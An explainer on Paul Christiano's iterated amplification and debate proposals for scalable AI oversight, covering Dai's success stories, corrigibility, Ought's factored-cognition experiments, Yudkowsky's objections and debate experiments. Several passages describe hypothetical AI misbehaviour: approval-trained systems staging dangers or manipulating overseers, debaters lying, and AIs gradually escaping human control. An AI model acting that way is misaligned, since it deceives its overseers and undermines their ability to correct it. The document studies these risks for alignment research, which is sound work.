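# Iterated amplification, debate and the plan for aligned AI that can compete

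## What the success story says

Iterated amplification and debate are training methods from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Both are meant to work even after AI systems become more capable than their human supervisors. In iterated amplification, a person uses many copies of an AI to answer questions that neither the person nor the AI could answer alone, and a new AI learns to produce the same answers quickly. In debate, two AIs argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, whose verdict serves as the training reward. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who worked at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center, began writing about amplification around 2016 and helped devise debate soon afterwards.

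Christiano had in mind a future in which many companies and governments build highly capable AI at roughly the same time. Nobody gets far enough ahead to impose terms on the rest, and no treaty stops anyone from building. But people who want an aligned AI can have one about as capable as any unaligned AI they could have built with the same resources. Because they don't fall behind by choosing it, humanity keeps its influence over what happens next.

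### Five success stories

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, gave this scenario a name in 2019. He had noticed that researchers who all spoke of building safe and efficient AI often meant different things by it, and he suggested asking each of them for a "success story": a scenario in which their line of research helps bring about a good future. (He credited the alignment researcher Rohin Shah with using the phrase this way first.) His own list had five entries:

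- Sovereign singleton: an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AI takes over the world and optimizes it according to some specification of human values.
- Pivotal tool: an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks performs one limited but decisive act, then stops and waits for instructions.
- Corrigible contender: an AI that follows its users' preferences and accepts correction competes on equal terms with other AIs, aligned or not.
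- Interim quality-of-life improver: world powers agree to hold back the most capable AI, and people make do with safe, limited systems while researchers work on the harder problem.
- Research assistant: a project with a small lead uses AI helpers to turn it into a larger one, on the way to one of the other stories.

Amplification and debate aim to produce what Dai calls a "corrigible contender", a semi-autonomous AI with no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on its understanding of the short-term preferences of some person or group, and it competes for resources and ultimately for influence over the future. People later disputed what "short-term preferences" meant.

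### What the contender needs and what it can do without

Dai compared his stories on seven points. These are his ratings for the contender beside those for the pivotal tool:

| | Corrigible contender | Pivotal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | High | Medium |
| Reliance on human safety | High | High |
| Capability lead required | None | High |
| Tolerates lost capability | No | Yes |
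| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No |
| Assumes restricted access | No | Yes |

The contender's developers need no lead over competing AIs and no international effort to prevent unaligned ones. They also don't have to restrict the aligned AI to a small circle of trusted users, as Dai assumed in the other four stories. This makes the contender attractive to anyone who expects AI development to stay competitive and doubts that governments will agree to stop it.

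The contender's disadvantage appears in the row about lost capability. Many safety measures make an AI weaker, slower or more expensive than an unaligned AI built from comparable resources, a difference researchers call the alignment tax. Dai rates the other four stories as able to tolerate at least some of this tax, but not the contender, because its unaligned rivals still exist and nothing restrains them.

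The owners of a pivotal tool, by contrast, might use it to disable the computing hardware of every rival project. Its inefficiency would then hardly matter, because no competitor would be left to exploit it. A project two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, but it needs a large lead to begin with. Success would also leave the owners with an extremely powerful AI that takes orders, in a world they had just thrown into turmoil, with many governments eager to get hold of it.

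By autonomy Dai meant the opposite of keeping a human in the loop. A pivotal tool can wait for its next order, but a contender that waited for a person to check every step would lose to AIs that didn't. Human checking would also limit the contender's choices as well as its speed. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics its user can't follow. A user who approves only what they understand permanently gives up all such designs. The contender therefore has to do a great deal unsupervised while remaining something its user can correct. This partly explains why Dai rated the difficulty of its safety problems "high", second only to that of the sovereign singleton, though he called these ratings subjective.

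The row "Reliance on human safety" reflects Dai's idea that human values may resemble a machine-learning system, which behaves sensibly on inputs like those it learned from and unpredictably on others. An aligned AI could give its users so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could offer them something like today's video games but far harder to resist. Or, while sincerely trying to help, it could come up with a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI that defers to its users will tend to act on their mistakes.

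Other people filled in this row differently. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thought the pivotal tool's reliance on human safety should be low, because he pictured careful people using it to shut down unsafe projects with as little disruption as possible. The reply, which seems right, was that the plan still depends on the people being safe, even if they are likely to be safe in the situation he described. Another reader proposed lowering the contender's rating to medium, arguing that the AI would act on what its users would prefer after reflection, not simply on what they said.

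### What "aligned" means here

The success story relies on a narrow definition of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He compares it to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly believing that their employer prefers them to oranges, is aligned. So is an assistant who overlooks a bad side effect, or even one who tries to build an aligned AI but builds an unaligned one.

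Intent alignment, as this came to be called, therefore concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano admitted that the definition is imprecise. Nobody can say exactly what it means for a neural network to "try" to do something, and it would be a mistake to infer this from the training objective. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't go through life trying to maximize it. He still preferred the narrow definition because broader ones include problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

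Dai thought this definition drew the line in the wrong place. It counts helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs, as competence, which makes them look less important than he believed they were. His worry is especially serious for a contender, because that story relies so much on its users. The definition also doesn't ensure that an AI performs well, since an AI can try its hardest to serve its user and still lose to every rival.

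In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano describes a corrigible AI as one that helps its user find and fix mistakes in how they built it, stay informed about what it is doing, and make better decisions. It also helps the user acquire resources and stay in effective control of them, which it must do to be competitive. It also turns off when the user presses the off button, because the user wants it off.

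Christiano also argued that a corrigible AI needn't start out perfect. An AI that has learned a slightly wrong version of its user's long-term values, and pursues that version for its own sake, can become the user's adversary. A corrigible AI with an equally rough idea of what its user wants can still recognize that the user would want that idea improved, so it helps correct it and builds successors that will help too. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles don't take a system off course. The argument is informal, and he mostly set aside the risk that the AI's predictions about its user would fail in unfamiliar situations, which he hoped to handle separately.

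Christiano described the outcome he wanted to avoid most clearly in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. He asked listeners to imagine AIs as bad employees, ten for every human being, doing almost all the important thinking and, by default, running most of the armies that matter. People would struggle to dismiss them, since nobody else could do the work as efficiently and the AIs might by then control the means of replacing them. He thought humans were more likely to lose track of events gradually than to end up in a war with machines. They would be like a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever comes of them. He guessed that alignment failures make the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation, an average that includes the futures in which no such failure happens.

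### Why start with techniques that already exist

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on what he called "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour using known techniques with enough computing power and data, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent. Ten years later that estimate looks cautious, since the leading systems are still neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data and with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a high score on some measure.

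He argued against waiting because he thought researchers would learn too little from it. In 2016, they could already write code that might, with enough computing power and a lot of tuning, become superhuman at earning reward, but nobody could write code for a system that would reliably pursue its user's aims. Researchers wouldn't learn how to build the second system by building the first, because by assumption the first requires no new insight into intelligence.

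Christiano argued that uncertainty about the details of future systems is hardly a reason to put off alignment work, even though some early work may be wasted. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown design choice, and the most likely option has probability p. A researcher who bets on that option has a chance p of doing useful work, so learning the answer in advance would speed up the research by a factor of at most 1/p, which is four if there are four equally likely designs. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work counts for perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, and prosaic AI is most probable if it arrives early.

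Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had a more basic objection. They thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that this is very hard to establish, since it covers every solution anyone might ever devise. And if it were true, firm evidence for it would be valuable, because everyone would then know they had to rely on coordination, and AI developers might be persuaded to change course.

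To show how prosaic AI could go wrong, Christiano imagined an organization run by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. While the system is fairly weak, it makes and sells cheaper widgets. Its shareholders can benefit as long as they control its hardware and reward signal, and the law can restrain it. A much more powerful version might also outdo human organizations at influencing governments, extorting money and manipulating people, and by then neither the shareholders nor the police could do much about it. Christiano saw no way to make reinforcement learning serve the shareholders' real interests, which, unlike profit, are not easy to calculate.

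Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned that last step. He pointed out that reward shapes a system's thinking during training but isn't necessarily the goal the system ends up with, so wisely chosen rewards might produce a system that does carry out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a trained system need not be trying to get reward, but he thought this was still very far from a known method for choosing the right rewards. His example still holds with a slight change. The organization may not be pursuing profit at all, but nobody has a reliable way to decide what it will pursue.

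The cautious response would be to deny such systems autonomy, or handicap them until people can keep control, and to get everyone to agree to do the same. Christiano objected that anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. If AIs running at full strength were far more capable than the handicapped ones honest companies used, a few defectors could rapidly overtake the honest majority. Some people might defect for no economic gain, because they would prefer a world dominated by AI. He compared the situation to the one created by nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably cope, but he found the risk of failure unacceptable and thought it would be higher if progress came quickly or politics was already tense.

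Research can therefore help by reducing the incentive to defect, which is the difference in performance between the AI people can control and the AI they can't. The smaller that difference, the less pressure any agreement has to withstand. If it were zero, most people would have no reason to cheat and the agreement would be almost unnecessary. Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there's a problem, though he added that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, because people like getting richer soon.

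### Five links

The success story depends on five claims, and support for one does little for the others. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. The story fails if any claim is false, but that wouldn't have to mean disaster. An aligned AI that can't quite keep up with its rivals might still serve as a research assistant, or be good enough if governments manage to coordinate.

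1. A training scheme yields an aligned agent. Amplification and debate are the candidates. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, rejects the amplification algorithms in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), but he thinks there may be something in the underlying idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of.

2. The agent matches unaligned ones. The comparison is with the unaligned benchmark, the most capable AI that someone could build from the same resources with no regard for alignment. Byrnes describes one way to fall short of it: if an AI consults a learned imitation of its human supervisor about each plan, it may be unable to judge a proposal in, say, nanotechnology that uses concepts the supervisor has never met.

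3. Equal capability preserves influence. People with AIs as good as their rivals' must be able to hold on to their share of resources and power. Christiano's argument is that they can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI would use.

4. Progress is gradual enough. If one project's AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, it would have no equals to contend with. Christiano told Filan that he expected something like one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete.

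5. A world of many competitors remains survivable. Aligned AIs answer to different users, who may want incompatible things and may be willing to fight over them, and an AI that does exactly what its user wants will help with the fighting.

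## Building the agent by amplification and distillation

Suppose a company wants to train an AI as a personal assistant. It could reward the AI according to how satisfied users are with the eventual results. An AI trained this way can discover strategies that no person would have thought of. But satisfaction is only a proxy for what users want, and a very capable AI may raise it in ways they would hate. The company could instead train the AI to copy a skilled human assistant. This is much less likely to go badly wrong, but the AI will never become much better than the person it copies.

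Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) presents Christiano's scheme for building an aligned AI that is far more capable than the best humans, even if people only know how to align AIs that stay close to human behaviour. In this scheme, the AI copies a person and their AI helpers working as a team, rather than the person alone.

### The loop

Cotra used the personal assistant as her example. Call the human overseer H.

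1. H trains a first model by a cautious method such as imitation. The model is no better than H at anything, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it.
2. H does the assistant's job with the copies' help. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another chooses lunch and a third balances the client's budget. H combines their work. This is the amplification step, and it produces a team that is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than H or the model alone.
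3. A new model learns to reproduce the team's decisions quickly. This is the distillation step.
4. H forms a new team with copies of the new model, and the process repeats.

In pseudocode:

```
A = untrained model
repeat:
    team = amplify(H, A)   # H works with many copies of A
    A = distill(team)      # a fast model learns to match the team
```

H is the same person in every round, and only the helpers change. In this version the model starts out untrained, so H's first helpers are useless and H ignores them. Cotra's description differs slightly because she assumed the first model would already have nearly human ability. A reader pointed out that this was misleading and that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

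The loop makes progress only while amplification adds more ability in each round than distillation loses. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, an explainer from 2020, gives a formula for this. If a model has ability X, amplification adds a, and distillation loses d, then the next model has ability X + a − d. Christiano, who commented on part of the draft, added that the rounds should happen during ordinary training, so they needn't take any extra time.

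The loop resembles the one behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network suggests promising moves. A search procedure uses those suggestions to explore many possible continuations and choose better moves than the network could on its own. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search chose, which makes the next search stronger. The search is the amplification, and the network's training is the distillation.

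But Go has rules that determine who won, and no such rules exist for a personal assistant's advice. The only standard is the one H applies when deciding which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The AI therefore has no crude outside score to exploit, but there is also nothing outside the process to correct the models if they gradually drift away from what H wants.

### Three conditions

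Cotra listed three properties that the scheme seems to need, while warning that they probably aren't sufficient.

- Distillation preserves alignment. Training a fast model on an aligned overseer must not give the model aims of its own, or lose anything important about what the overseer values.
- Amplification preserves alignment. It must be possible to combine many copies of an aligned model without the combination starting to pursue something that nobody wanted.
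- Some people can reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating. Cotra assumed that there is a threshold of general ability above which someone could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as intelligent as themselves. At least some human experts must be above it.

The argument for safety works like mathematical induction. If the current model is aligned, so is the team built from it, and so is the next model. A failure in any round can therefore spread to all later rounds. Cotra left open how much the extra training would cost.

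### Copying the overseer or winning its approval

The word "distill" covers two quite different kinds of training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simpler one, imitative amplification, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a human who answers questions with access to that same model. In the other kind, the team rates what the model does, and the model learns to act in ways that get high ratings.

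Christiano prefers approval. In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he stressed that the approval has to come from a person working with AIs, because a person alone wouldn't understand at all what the model was doing.

One reason to prefer approval is that no model imitates perfectly, and a demonstration doesn't show which departures from it matter. An assistant that copies an email but changes the greeting has done little harm, but if it changes the time of the meeting, it has failed. A judge can tell the model which changes matter. The nonprofit Ought, which ran experiments on splitting up problems, similarly wrote in *What we do and why* (2019) that demonstrations need an additional measure of how far a model's behaviour is from the behaviour they show.

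Approval also brings back some of the danger that imitation was meant to avoid, because the model is again trying to get a high score. One reader of Cotra's post wondered whether an AI rewarded for reasonable actions would create situations in which its actions looked especially reasonable, such as endangering people so that it could be seen saving them. The reply was that this depends on how the rewards are calculated and how far ahead the AI looks. If the reward is the change in how good the situation seems to a person, the AI loses as much by creating a danger as it gains by removing it. But a model could still make a situation seem better than it is, so approval is a safe target only if the team can detect any deception the model might try.

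### A tree of 156 answers

Suppose H answers a question by asking five sub-questions, each of which splits into five more, until there are three levels below the top. The complete tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 answers.

Nobody has to write out the whole tree. In the first round, the model learns to answer the simplest questions, which H can answer alone. In the second, H answers slightly harder questions by consulting the model five times, so the tree contains six answers, H's and the model's five. The equivalent tree has 31 answers in the third round and 156 in the fourth, but H still does only one step of splitting and combining for each question. At the end, the distilled model answers the top question in one pass, without sub-questions.

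The risk of mistakes also grows with the tree. If each answer is independently right 99 percent of the time and nobody corrects anything, the chance that all 156 are right is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21 percent. With one more level, and so 781 answers, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because some wrong sub-answers won't affect the final answer and H may notice when two of them conflict. But amplification still needs a way to remove errors about as fast as it adds them.

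The simplest way is to put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all 156 answers right rises to about 95 percent. This takes three times as many calls.

The gain from voting depends mostly on the copies making independent errors. If a tenth of the errors come from questions that the model gets wrong every time, all three copies will give the same wrong answer to those questions, and the chance of a perfect tree is about 82 percent. If all the errors are like that, voting doesn't help and the chance stays at 21 percent.

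Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting can make a very long task reliable when conditions are good. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a small language model and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which tended to come from faulty reasoning and made repeated errors on the same step more common. The system made every move correctly.

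But the researchers had told the model the overall strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Each move also had a single right answer, so a program could count votes by checking for exact matches. Christiano's intended uses include questions like which of two public transport plans is better. Two good answers to such a question may share hardly a sentence, so comparing them takes judgment, which can also be wrong.

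Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two responses and checked their choices against trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, while three independent judges with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98 percent.

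H's helpers will probably be worse in this respect, since they are copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among models that share a developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models. Good error correction would therefore need different ways of approaching a question, or checks that don't rely on the model's own opinion. It would also have to deal with bad intentions, since an argument that persuades one copy to mislead H may well persuade them all.

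### The first experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the loop on five small computing problems:

- Apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 64 times and say where a given item ends up.
- Work out the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which depend on earlier ones.
- Add up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern with blanks in it.
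- Find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.
- Find the label belonging to the group that contains a given point.

A hand-written program took the place of the human. It split each kind of question into simpler ones but didn't solve the problems directly. For example, it split the question of where an item ends up after 20 shuffles into where the item is after 10, and then where an item starting from there would be after another 10. The simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, got correct answers automatically.

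The researchers trained two models at the same time. One learned to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers, so the researchers rarely had to call the program. This predictor worked with copies of the second, main model to answer questions, and the main model learned to give the same answers directly. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved towards size 64 as the model's accuracy improved.

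The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown, and needed about twice as much computation per question. The aim was to match supervised learning with less information, so this counts as a success. Amplification also needed far less expert help. The program supplied 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions, depending on the task, whereas supervised learning took tens of millions of examples.

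This was useful evidence that the training process can work at all. The main model's training target kept changing as the model improved, so the process could easily have been unstable. The experiments also showed, on a small scale, how errors build up. The main model was always a little less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was a little less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones the team used to answer them. The program's one safeguard was to return a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

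The researchers acknowledged that no person had to split up a question, that every problem had a known method of solution, and that they used imitation and didn't try training on approval. They could also choose a set of training questions that already contained all the necessary sub-questions, whereas someone working on a real problem would have to design such a set. Christiano and Amodei explained in the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that using people would have introduced complications and that they planned to do it later.

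The results also provide almost no evidence about the first two of Cotra's conditions, because a model that finds the shortest path through a network has little opportunity to pursue the wrong goal, even when it gets the answer wrong.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought studied whether people can split up difficult problems. Ought (2018) used the term "factored cognition" for answering hard questions by dividing the thinking among workers who each handle a small piece without knowing the whole problem. Language models were too weak to do this at the time, so Ought mostly used people instead.

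In one series of experiments, groups of 7 to 10 people worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each person saw one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass sub-questions to others. Ought (2018) reported in its December update that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split them up. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished few of them. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

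Another experiment, called Relay, let people work however they liked, but only for ten minutes each. They worked on mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, four of which they solved.

That number is hard to interpret. Some of the participants couldn't have solved these puzzles on their own, and people sometimes introduced bugs and passed them on to strangers. A 2020 retrospective, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, concluded that the experiment hadn't been particularly informative, because the failures might have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

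In 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers piece by piece to having them judge answers piece by piece. It expected judging to be easier in many cases, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. It had also found that even moderately interesting tasks required enormous trees of subtasks.

In the new experiments, a judge decided between two answers to a question about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read it, but one was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each time they disagreed, another judge chose between their replies in the same way. This is close to debate, the other training scheme. The trees still got too big. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 22 participants, and never produced an answer. Ought said it hadn't yet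 shown that the method worked reliably.

In the next and most careful test, Ought (2020) had experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and make claims about them that were very likely true or very likely false. For each claim, one expert built a small argument from supporting claims and quotations, and another added quotations meant to undermine it. Participants then judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument. If they found any step unconvincing, the claim counted as false.

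The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most detailed arguments, which had about four steps on average, the method classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 true ones.

Those figures are flattering, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. The participants also disagreed widely about individual steps. The results didn't show whether longer arguments worked better than shorter ones, which matters a lot because amplification needs deeper trees to be better than shallow ones.

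One mistake involved a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The claim seemed convincing because its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but one of them has graduated from college, according to the full review. The evidence against the claim was too scattered across the review to fit into a short quotation. In other cases, the judges didn't notice that a necessary piece of evidence was missing, which is an easy mistake to make when people see only one step of an argument.

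Wei Dai commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive, and asked whether there would be more. His assessment seems fair, since the texts were short, the trees were small, and the participants had little practice. The experiments show that splitting up thought is slow and fragile for beginners, but they leave open whether there is a limit to what it can achieve.

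### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out his doubts about the scheme in March 2018, and MIRI later published them with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that Christiano had a plausible answer to each difficulty, but the answers seemed to require different versions of the scheme. He couldn't see a single version that resolved all the difficulties.

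Yudkowsky first disputed the claim that amplification preserves alignment. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating symbols, so that people outside seem to be conversing with a Chinese speaker. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese even though the person inside didn't, and that the person's good character wouldn't make the room good, because they wouldn't know what it was saying. Christiano had described a large system of people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that if it comes to understand something that none of its members do, their good intentions can't govern how it uses that understanding.

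Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on a general rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes unaligned because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that didn't do this and combine them in ways that added ability without introducing such optimization. This aim is coherent, but it restates Cotra's second condition without yet explaining how to meet it.

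Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete explanation of how any number of agents with limited knowledge and time could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. The agents in his example start out knowing only arithmetic and have one day to work, which is long enough to learn algebra. He suspected that they could do it only by blindly carrying out the steps of some other intelligent program. He also expected that if the system searched for whatever made its members approve, it would learn to manipulate them.

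Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned search, and that the scheme fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was really about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. The Ought experiments are the obvious evidence, but none of their tasks was nearly as difficult as inventing calculus.

Yudkowsky also objected that amplification lacks an outside score. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training new networks to imitate its longer runs won't take them past that limit unless they also get a signal of who is winning. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a serious restriction, because he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually converge on good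 enough answers to the questions that matter.

Yudkowsky liked the scheme's use of imitation most, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. Training on results offers no such guarantee, which he illustrated with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Testing whether the program works is easy, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a good programmer wouldn't add anything like that, but one that is only good enough to fool a human observer might add anything the observer can't detect.

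He also doubted that anyone could build an exact imitation safely. Copying someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them, just as a person is smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy a person perfectly would already be extremely powerful, and its developers would need some other way to align it first.

Christiano agreed with nearly all of this and said that he wasn't counting on exact imitation. He planned for a smarter overseer to inspect the model's internal workings and notice harmful side effects, and for separate techniques to find the situations in which the model was most likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely give up hope for his approach. (The first later grew into research on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it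 knows.) So Christiano didn't intend to build the version of amplification that Yudkowsky found most promising, and his own version depended on solving two open problems besides amplification itself.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreement on overhead. Yudkowsky remembered Christiano suggesting that a developer might train a million different predictors and discard the unfaithful ones, which would require about a million times the resources. Christiano said he had offered this only as one possibility and had since become pessimistic about it. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

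Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because he thought very few ideas made progress on any part of the problem. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but thought anyone trying to align a system built by machine learning would face most of them.

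## Building the agent by debate

Amplification depends on someone who can split a hard question into useful parts. In debate, the AIs split the question and the person only has to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after trying to understand amplification better.

### The game

1. Two AIs, here named Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
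3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

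Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bob has already beaten her original answer.

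The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a false statement gives the opponent an easy way to win, and both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They worried, for example, that judges would reject a sound argument against something they already believed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the question of whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

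### What perfect debaters could settle

The case for debate comes partly from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a judge can check quickly, even if the proof is hard to find. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) One example is seating wedding guests so that no enemies share a table. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and almost certainly much more, such as perfect play in many board games with a limit on the number of moves.

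A judge who checks a single proposed answer can handle problems in NP. Letting an opponent reply allows the judge to handle more problems, and so does each further round. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead a quick judge to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to a half she got wrong. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 100 digits, which nobody could count one by one, about 330 splits would be enough.

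The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) considered a computation done by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits.

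But these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the analogy as a sign that debate might be limited by the AIs' ability and training rather than by human supervision.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

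The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four.

Two debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it could win against all nine wrong digits. It did so on 88.9 percent of the images with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four.

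Those figures come from games in which the liar had to name a digit at the start. When the liar could adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Debate therefore works much better if the debaters have to commit to their answers early.

This test was very favourable to honesty, because a debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. A search program, rather than trained debaters, picked the moves with full access to the judge. The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage in a small game with reliable evidence, but we can conclude little from it about arguments in ordinary language.

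### From debater to agent

A corrigible AI that can compete has to act as well as answer questions. The simplest way to train one is to hold debates about what it should do next. Alice proposes an action, Bob criticizes it or proposes a better one, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts Alice's policy, the rule by which she chooses actions, so that she proposes winning actions more often. This takes one debate per action during training, but afterwards Alice can act without debating.

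*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that submits a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice defends the function by going through it step by step, and Bob disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

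People couldn't judge every action of a busy agent, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts. They hoped the finished agent would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures, since debate doesn't restrict how the network is built. But they thought it could fall behind, because learning to debate might use up some of the model's capacity, and a rival that learned in a simulated world could practise much faster than an agent that needed human verdicts.

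Debate examines far fewer answers than amplification relies on. The earlier tree of 156 answers has three levels below the top. In a debate, Alice gives her top answer and the five sub-answers that support it, and Bob chooses the sub-answer he disputes. They repeat this with the disputed answer until they reach a question simple enough for the judge. The debate therefore follows a single path of four answers out of the 156.

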